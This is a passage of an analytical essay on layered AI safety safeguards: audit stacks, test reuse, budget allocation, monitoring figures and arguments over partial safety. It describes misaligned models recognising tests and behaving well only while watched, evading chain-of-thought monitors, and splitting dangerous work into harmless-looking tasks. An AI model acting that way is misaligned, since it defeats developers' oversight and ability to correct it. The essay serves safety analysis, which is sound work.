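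Bowman reaches this number by considering what a model would have to do to escape all the checks. It would have to plan harm without any sign of the plan in its written reasoning or in the internal activity that researchers can interpret, even while testers altered its inputs and internal states however they liked. It would also have to distinguish real opportunities to cause harm from many artificial ones. He expected that models would do little more reasoning out of sight than they did in 2025, and that people would be spot-checking their work.

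He also had some evidence that the checks find different things. In an audit at Anthropic, several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests missed, although the conditions were favourable. He also knew of essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would know about a case that every method had missed.

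The figure of half a dozen is a judgement, and how sound it is depends on how independently the checks fail. If six checks each miss 30% of misaligned models and fail independently, together they miss 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If a tenth of each check's misses instead come from a cause shared by all six, the beta-factor model puts the combined miss rate at about 3%, over 40 times as high. Bowman recognises that failures may be correlated, and suggests studying deliberately misaligned models to find out where they are.

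Bowman would also have a team attack the whole set of checks. Researchers who know every check would try to build a misaligned model that gets past all of them and then does something that would be severely harmful if it were real. If the researchers succeed, developers know that the checks are inadequate and have an idea of what to improve. If they fail, he counts that as only indirect evidence of safety, because there are far more ways for a model to be misaligned than any team could try.

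### What reusing the tests does

Bowman concedes that developers who keep changing a model until the tests stop raising warnings may end up with a bad model that the tests can't detect, rather than a good one.

A simple calculation shows when this is likely. Let u be the chance that one attempt at training produces a misaligned model, and m the chance that such a model passes every check. If aligned models always pass, and developers keep trying until a model does, then

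chance that the model is misaligned = um / (um + 1 − u)

average number of attempts = 1 / (um + 1 − u)

| Attempts that produce a misaligned model (u) | Average attempts if m = 5% | Chance that the final model is misaligned if m = 5% | The same if m = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 31.0% | 64.3% |
| 99% | 16.8 | 83.2% | 95.2% |

The same set of checks can therefore give good or terrible results, depending on how often ordinary training goes wrong. Bowman likewise says that the danger depends partly on how likely you thought misalignment was to begin with. A developer whose model passes on the second attempt has some reason for confidence, but one who needs seventeen attempts should suspect that u is high and that the final model passed because it was hard to catch.

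In this calculation, repetition does no harm as long as u and m stay the same. The results get worse if fixes raise m, as in the last column. A fix aimed at the cause of a problem may lower u, but one that only stops the check from firing leaves the bad aim in place and makes it harder to detect.

Bowman thinks developers with excellent versions of all his proposed checks could perhaps repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening the checks much. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a misaligned model could pass after a handful of rounds. If many rounds are needed, he suggests adding new checks late in the process. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution when they scored their automated researchers' fixes on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A check loses the benefit of being new once developers start using its results to adjust the training.

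*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* presents a more basic objection to plans of this sort. If developers can make AI safe by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong, humanity will probably survive anyway. AI kills everyone mostly in worlds where this process fails, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those worlds.

That is a good reason for some researchers to study the failures that testing won't reveal, but a weaker reason for developers to neglect the loop, which only helps if somebody runs it well. Bowman focuses on cases of intermediate difficulty, where alignment is achievable but ordinary training could still go wrong. In those cases, a company in a hurry could cause a disaster by skipping the audits or ignoring their results.

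### Models that recognise tests or hide their reasoning

Bowman also accepts that some misaligned models would actively try to subvert the checks. The simplest way would be to recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests. When a model does so, its good behaviour gives developers less information, although the model isn't necessarily misaligned and may behave the same way outside the test.

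Checks that rely on watching what a model does can all fail for the same reason if the model recognises that it is being tested. If one misaligned model in ten recognises all such tests and behaves well during them, at least 10% of misaligned models will pass, however many behavioural tests the developer adds. More realistic tests would help, as would checks on the model's internal activity.

Bowman mentions models that respond to evidence of the date, or of other facts about their situation, that testers can't fake. He would also distrust the whole set of checks if a model misbehaved when testers staged an opportunity to do so, but the methods that examine its internal activity showed nothing wrong.

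Many of the checks work better if developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, and warned that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

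According to OpenAI, models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors of written reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows that Astra can evade them but gives little indication of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text, which suggests that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions, so a model can behave better on average even as its violations become harder for developers to notice.

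The model's design may matter more in the long run. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more processing before it writes anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several AI safety experts, who feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

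Bowman's case for six checks depended partly on models not doing much more reasoning out of sight, which he assumed would hold if recent trends in model design continued. If models do start reasoning more out of sight, as the experts fear, several of his checks will weaken at once. Developers would then have to rely more on methods that read internal activity directly, and test again whether six checks are enough.

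### Whether designs that fail can add up to one that works

Bowman's plan assumes that repeated correction can produce an aligned model. Nardo (2022) went further in *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* and hoped that methods that fail alone might succeed together. Charlie Steiner compared this to building a fusion reactor from twenty designs that don't work.

Steiner gave several reasons. A reactor feature helps only in a particular design. Some features were bad ideas from the start and may cancel out the good ones. Others conflict, as when one needs outside resources and another cuts the reactor off from them. Useful combinations may exist, but an engineer will miss them without carefully adjusting the parts to each other.

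The commenter DragonGod replied that layering is better suited to measures that limit a system, such as isolating it or penalising actions that change its surroundings too much, than to methods of giving it good aims. But DragonGod thought Nardo's central hypothesis was probably false, expected alignment to have a fairly simple solution, and advised Nardo to drop the hypothesis from the argument.

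A reactor produces power only if all its essential parts work, whereas a stack of safeguards can prevent harm if any one of them works. Suppose twenty components each have a 10% chance of working, independently of one another. The chance that all of them work is 0.1²⁰, which is effectively zero, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Steiner's comparison is therefore a strong argument against building good aims out of methods that each fail to produce them, but a much weaker one against containing a system whose aims are bad.

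Some of his objections still apply to containment, though. Safeguards can conflict, as reactor parts can. For example, a sandbox might block the connection a monitor needs to send alarms. Nardo also expected some conflicts, and warned that tools for inspecting and changing an AI system's internals could make it less safe if the system used them to modify itself.

Containment also has to last. Chris Leong, who also commented on Nardo's proposal, doubted the approach because a system that runs long enough, in enough different circumstances, may be virtually certain to produce some rare outcomes. Suppose a contained model makes 1,000 attempts a day to do something harmful, and its safeguards stop all but one in a million. The chance that at least one succeeds is 31% in the first year and 67% over three years, even if the model learns nothing from its failures. Developers shouldn't let this go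 on for even three days. Containment is much more useful if blocked attempts lead them to switch the model off and find out what went wrong in its training, as Bowman proposes.

### How capable a model the approach could handle

The people who defend layering don't expect it to work at every level of capability. Another of Nardo's commenters, beren, thought that aligning AI successfully would in practice mean applying many methods to one system in parallel. But beren expected this to work only for the relatively near-term systems that precede superintelligence, not for a system that had improved itself far beyond human ability. Developers would therefore also have to prevent uncontrolled self-improvement, which beren hoped layered methods could help with.

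Bowman similarly expects both of his main assumptions to start failing once models reason substantially better than people. Existing training methods may no longer produce aligned models, so the loop might never end. A model much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might also get past the checks in ways no human tester could have anticipated, so the loop might end with a misaligned model. For a superintelligent system, Delaney would prefer one strong safety argument, simple enough to check at every step, over many weaker ones. He admits that such arguments are hard to find and may contain mistakes.

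Bowman hopes that developers will by then have aligned models of roughly human ability that can do much of the research needed for the next stage. To do that research well, the models will need to be good at reasoning about AI safety, which is also the skill he expects to make the checks fail. Developers would therefore rely on the checks most heavily close to the point where the checks stop working. He admits that it will not be easy to tell when a model has reached that point, but he expects substantial evidence from capability tests, attempts to defeat the checks, and warning signs from earlier models.

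## What cheapness buys and what it leaves out

Even a safeguard that holds up against determined attackers protects only the companies that install it. Competing developers are more likely to install a cheap safeguard, but having one may let them put off harder and more expensive work.

### Why developers adopt what costs little

An AI company that spends heavily on safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the public version of the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

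A weaker safeguard can prevent more harm than a stronger one if more developers adopt it. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Safeguard X cuts that chance by 30% and costs so little that nine of them install it. Safeguard Y cuts it by 80%, but only three will pay for it. Without safeguards, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 a year. X lowers it to 0.073 and Y to 0.076, so X does slightly better. X's lead would be larger if the developers who turned down Y were also the most careless, as they probably would be.

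In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company where safeguards must be even less of a burden. The company is rushing and doesn't take misalignment seriously, but a team of ten employees does. The team can install whatever safeguards it likes, as long as the company finds tolerating the team easier than firing it. The safeguards must use little computing power and be very easy for other employees to comply with, because the company will drop anything that makes someone else's work harder. They can still be complicated if the team handles all the complexity itself.

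Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's computing power. One commenter thought 0.3% more likely, though still enough for useful work. The commenter's bigger objection was that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work, with the possible exception of monitoring that reviews the company's own AI systems after they have acted. If so, staff time and disruption may limit a small team more than computing costs do. A classifier that adds less than 1% to computation could still fail in such a company if it keeps interrupting the engineers.

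Developers do sometimes accept large costs. The Indian Express reports in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also points to very strict filtering of biology, the delayed release of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. The blogger thezvi agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these steps cost the company a lot, though he thinks other considerations forced its hand in several cases. But he also says Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. A cheap filter may survive a change of policy because nobody gains much by removing it, whereas costly safeguards depend on managers continuing to pay for them.

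### What one company says it spends

Few figures on safety spending are public. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research and development driven by AI systems.

The estimate covers a single week, 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* One large training run could make any week unusual. Anthropic also decided for itself which projects counted as safety work. These included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

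Computing power is a poor measure of effort because some safety research needs skilled people far more than processors. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls its estimates conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share of money or staff devoted to safety could therefore be well above 6%. The Indian Express reports that the draft prospectus gives no figure for safety research and describes the returns on safety investment as unclear.

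Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical and the 6% applies to that whole category, safety research used roughly $356 million of computing in six months, or 4% of the total bill. This presumably excludes the cost of running safeguards on customers' conversations.

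Pledged and proposed shares have been much larger. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's, because each is a share of something different.

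Outsiders could check such figures if companies recorded each computing job, who ran it and what it was for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such records as a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. They warn that a basic version would leave loopholes, which companies under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to use. They think extra measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error would be small compared with the 66% share for capability research in their no-slowdown example, but as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

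### How to divide a budget

A developer with a fixed budget should put each additional dollar where it removes the most risk. Let xᵢ be the amount spent on layer i, and mᵢ(xᵢ) the miss rate it buys. If the layers fail independently, so that their miss rates multiply, a little more money for layer i lowers the remaining risk R at the rate

R × [−mᵢ′(xᵢ) / mᵢ(xᵢ)]

where mᵢ′ is the slope of the miss rate as spending rises. Every layer has the same R in front, so the money should go to the layer whose own miss rate would fall by the largest *percentage*.

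Suppose the developer has $4 million and can build up to four layers. In the first case, returns diminish. A layer misses 50% of attacks if the developer spends $1 million on it, 33% at $2 million, 25% at $3 million and 20% at $4 million. In the second case, returns increase because a half-finished layer does little. The layer misses 95% of attacks at $1 million, 80% at $2 million, 40% at $3 million and 5% at $4 million. A sandbox might be like this, since closing nine of its ten exits barely slows down an AI system that can find the tenth.

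| How the developer spends $4 million | Risk left, diminishing returns | Risk left, increasing returns |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million on each of four layers | 6.3% | 81.5% |
| $2 million on each of two layers | 11.1% | 64.0% |
| $4 million on one layer | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Four layers leave less than a third as much risk as one layer when returns diminish, but four weak layers leave 16 times as much risk as one good layer when returns increase. Many real safeguards probably combine the two patterns, doing little until someone finishes the essential parts and improving slowly after that. In that case, the developer should finish one layer before starting the next.

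Diminishing returns are a reason to spread money across several layers only if each extra million dollars cuts a layer's miss rate by a smaller percentage than the last. Suppose instead that each million halves the miss rate, from 100% to 50%, then 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. Each million spent on that layer stops fewer attacks than the one before, but spending $1 million on each of four layers would also leave 6.25%. The reason for having several layers would then have to be something else, such as covering different routes or guarding against a hidden flaw in one of them.

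Delaney gives examples of both patterns. The thousandth nuclear warhead adds far less to deterrence than the tenth, so a country that already has many should spend on other defences. But a funder who can pay for only one researcher may do better to concentrate on a single layer. Some layers are also much better value from the start. Delaney suggests that early in the Covid pandemic, faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been a better use of resources than masks, contact tracing and lockdowns.

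The table overstates the benefit of cheap layers if they fail together, as Dung and Mai expect of several inexpensive alignment techniques. If 10% of attacks beat every cheap layer, the four-layer figure in the first column rises from 6.3% to 15.6%, and the developer might do better with one expensive layer that stops those attacks.

### Expensive safeguards for the few most dangerous tasks

A company could reserve expensive safeguards for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could end in catastrophe, and run everything else as usual. Those safeguards might include repeated checks of every action, or a different model built to be transparent and tested much more thoroughly. This would make the company harder for rivals to undercut than if it paid for such safeguards on every task.

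If a share q of tasks gets the expensive treatment, which makes a task cost k times as much as normal, then

average cost per task = 1 + q(k − 1)

If q is 0.1% and k is 100, the average cost is 1.099, an increase of about 10%. If q is 1%, the average cost nearly doubles, to 1.99. A company that can afford to treat one task in a thousand this way may refuse to treat one in a hundred.

How many tasks the company treats depends mainly on how well it can identify the dangerous ones. Suppose one task in 1,000 is dangerous and the selection step finds 95% of them. The table shows how the step's false alarm rate changes the cost when k is 100.

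| Harmless tasks flagged by mistake | Share of tasks treated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095% | 1.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.195% | 1.19 |
| 1% | 1.094% | 2.08 |

In the last row, over 90% of the expensive safeguard's runs are on harmless tasks. The selection step also limits how many dangerous tasks the expensive safeguard can catch. If the selection step misses 5% of dangerous tasks and the expensive safeguard misses 1% of those it receives, 5.95% still get through. Even if the expensive safeguard missed none, 5% would get through. A safeguard that raised the cost of every task by 10% would do at least as well by this measure if it missed no more than 5.95% of dangerous tasks.

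Some sensitive tasks are easy to identify. Training and releasing a new model is more sensitive than tidying a spreadsheet, and moving a large company's main database is riskier than moving a copy on one laptop. But attackers and misaligned models will try to make dangerous work look routine, perhaps by splitting it into small tasks that each seem harmless. The step that selects sensitive tasks therefore needs the same adversarial testing as any other safeguard.

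A company can avoid much of this problem by controlling access. Businesses give a few trusted people access to the bank account and make everyone else ask, so they don't have to guess which employee is about to misuse it. An AI company could likewise make certain actions possible only through a heavily guarded system. A misaligned model would then gain little by disguising its task, because the ordinary system couldn't perform the action. But this works only for dangers that require access the company controls, and a model needs no special access to give a novice advice about pathogens.

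Anthropic already concentrates human attention in a similar way. An automated monitor checks every action of its internal research agents before they carry it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. A second monitor reviews the agents' records afterwards. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the highest-priority cases. Business Today reports that it flags one or two records per 1,000, so people look at roughly one record in one to two million. This leaves few enough cases for people to review carefully, but the figures don't include how many serious cases the monitors missed.

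### Who should pay for more safety research

A company that wants to do more safety research has to take the computing power from something else. Gan models a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how much progress slows. The question is whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research.

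Taking computing power from customers reduces their service somewhat now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but keeps the developer at each dangerous level for longer. It also delays the end of capability research, when its computing power becomes available to customers.

Gan therefore finds that the answer depends on how much computing power customers could use after that day. If their share would rise above 63.5%, the computing power for the extra safety research should come from customers. Below that, some should come from capability research as well. Customers lose more from a delay if they are waiting for a large increase in service.

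In Gan's main example, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. If the developer also does more of its safety research early, when what it learns protects against more of the later risk, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Cutting capability research too lowers it by less than one more percentage point. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as consequences of that scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

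Safety research has diminishing returns in this model. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Nearly tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only about 36%. The model could understate the value of a large increase if safety research needs a minimum scale before it achieves much, as in the example with increasing returns.

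In Gan's model, capability research becomes the cheaper source of funds when it uses more than 64% of computing power. Gan concludes that this applies to Anthropic, because its accounts show that at least 73% of computing costs fell outside service to paying customers. But the 73% also includes free access for users, safety research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Removing the highest estimate for free access leaves 66%, and taking off 6% of that for safety leaves about 62%, just below the 64% threshold. The accounts are therefore too vague to show which source would be cheaper for Anthropic.

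### Whether small measures displace harder work

Delaney worries that the central problem of giving superintelligent AI the right aims may seem so hard that most safety researchers will build many less important safeguards instead of really trying to solve it. He thinks somebody will eventually have to solve it unless weaker AI systems can, and he considers using those systems probably the main reasonable plan.

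Measurement adds to this danger. A researcher can test a new filter in weeks and publish a number, while someone working on the theory of alignment may have nothing to show for years. Funders and employers can easily reward work like the filter more. Automated researchers could widen the gap, since they do best on problems with a clear score.

Alignment researchers have had a similar dispute over pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internals to help with practical tasks without first trying to explain the whole model. One such task is stopping a model from behaving differently in tests. One critic complained that large parts of the field no longer aim to solve misalignment and mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He accepted that practical engineering might reduce the risk, but only with luck, and said it could also do harm. He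 wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know *in advance* whether a solution would work.

A defender of practical work replied that most progress comes from engineering in this broad sense. The defender argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or limiting what an untrusted model can do, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand. Another participant thought the field had put too much weight on principled approaches in the past and might now be giving them too little.

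They disagree partly about whether small improvements reliably reduce the risk. If the improvements do, the theoretical work they displace has to be very promising to be worth more. But if their benefits are as uncertain as the critic thinks, losing even a little fundamental research could outweigh them.

The objection also assumes that the two kinds of work draw on the same people and money. An engineer who builds monitors might otherwise have built products, in which case no safety research is lost. But a funder who moves a theorist's grant to a filter project does displace harder work. Funders could limit this by setting aside part of their budget for problems without a benchmark. Delaney sees the ability to use many kinds of talent as an advantage of having many layers.

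### False assurance

Visible safeguards can also make people too confident, as better brakes did for some drivers. If a safeguard has miss rate m, and a company expands its use of AI by a factor u because it trusts the safeguard, then

new risk / old risk = m × u

If a safeguard leaves a fraction m of the risk per use and use grows by a factor of u, total risk falls only if u is less than 1/m. A safeguard that removes 20% of the risk per use becomes counterproductive once use grows by more than 25%, while one that removes 95% helps until use has grown twentyfold. A developer who installs a modest safeguard should therefore be careful about treating it as a reason to expand use.

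The usual defence of imperfect measures is that good ones would take too long to develop. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, estimates that research alone could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. He wants companies to develop risk management the way they develop products, by adopting an early version, finding its faults and revising it. His example is the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises certain protections if its models reach a certain capability.

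Karnofsky partly shares the concern about false assurance. He warns companies not to confuse these early practices with risk management in mature industries, and he expects the practices will often lack a proper explanation or justification. He suggests that critics focus less on this lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

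Revising its framework is a reasonable sign that a company is learning, but a revision can weaken the framework as well as strengthen it. In one revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, so critics need to check what each revision changed. A company could also publish the miss rate beside every safeguard it advertises, so that customers and investors know how much risk remains.

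### The argument that partial safety makes failure worse

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safeguards could be harmful even if they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her is a mistake. Similarly, a safeguard that only delays an AI disaster may allow it to happen when AI is more powerful.

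Their argument has four premises:

1. *Certain failure*: a safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison*: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. *Common decency*: we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

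Together, these claims imply that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so everyday errors and small frauds don't count. They also exempt measures that don't obviously make the technology more dangerous over time, such as checklists for aircraft maintenance.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Let p be the chance of failure in each year without an earlier one, and suppose the damage from a failure starts at 1 and grows by half every year. Then

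expected damage = p + p(1 − p) × 1.5 + p(1 − p)² × 1.5² + …

If the danger never ends, failure is certain to come eventually. If it ends after three years, only the first three terms count.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected damage, danger never ends | Expected damage, danger ends after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.16 |
| 45% | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 10% | no limit | 0.42 |

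Better safeguards make the expected outcome worse in the middle column, as Cappelen and colleagues say, but they improve it in the last column, because there AI may get through the dangerous period without a failure. Gan makes this more hopeful assumption in the main model, reasoning that a very capable AI system still under human control might help align its successors.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply and match each to the premise they think it denies.

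| Reply | Premise denied | Why safeguards might still help | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Certain failure | Safety can improve faster than the danger grows | Safety needs near-perfect precision and depends on fallible people, while doing damage is easy |
| Mitigation | Getting worse | People can limit the damage from a failure | Repairing damage is even harder, and some of it is permanent |
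| Holism | Comparison | What matters is the total effect, including lessons learned and benefits gained | The same problem arises with each new failure, and the benefits are speculative |

They add that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a random lapse in safety could cause a disaster, and a lapse would do more harm the later it happened.

They seem to match holism with the wrong premise. A holist can accept the third premise, that safeguards let AI become more powerful before it first fails, and still deny the second, that the world will be worse as a result. In one of their own examples, a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, because that attack now hits the town, but fewer people die overall.

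The example also depends on what happens after a failure. An early fall helps the climber only if it keeps her off the higher parts of the cliff. If developers would carry on much as before after an early disaster, letting it happen would kill people without preventing the larger one. If they would stop or become far more careful, the argument is stronger. Cappelen and colleagues suspect that a small disaster would have some influence on later ones, and they suggest that a good safety record could make a final catastrophe come sooner by attracting more funding. But they accept that the overall effect of safeguards is complicated when disaster will come anyway.

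They also describe a safeguard to which their argument may not apply. If someone fixed handles to the cliff, the climber could get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell. A strict limit on which computers an AI agent can reach is like the handles, because it also contains the damage if the agent goes wrong. A filter is more like the chalk if it makes a model safe enough to sell but does nothing once the model has failed.
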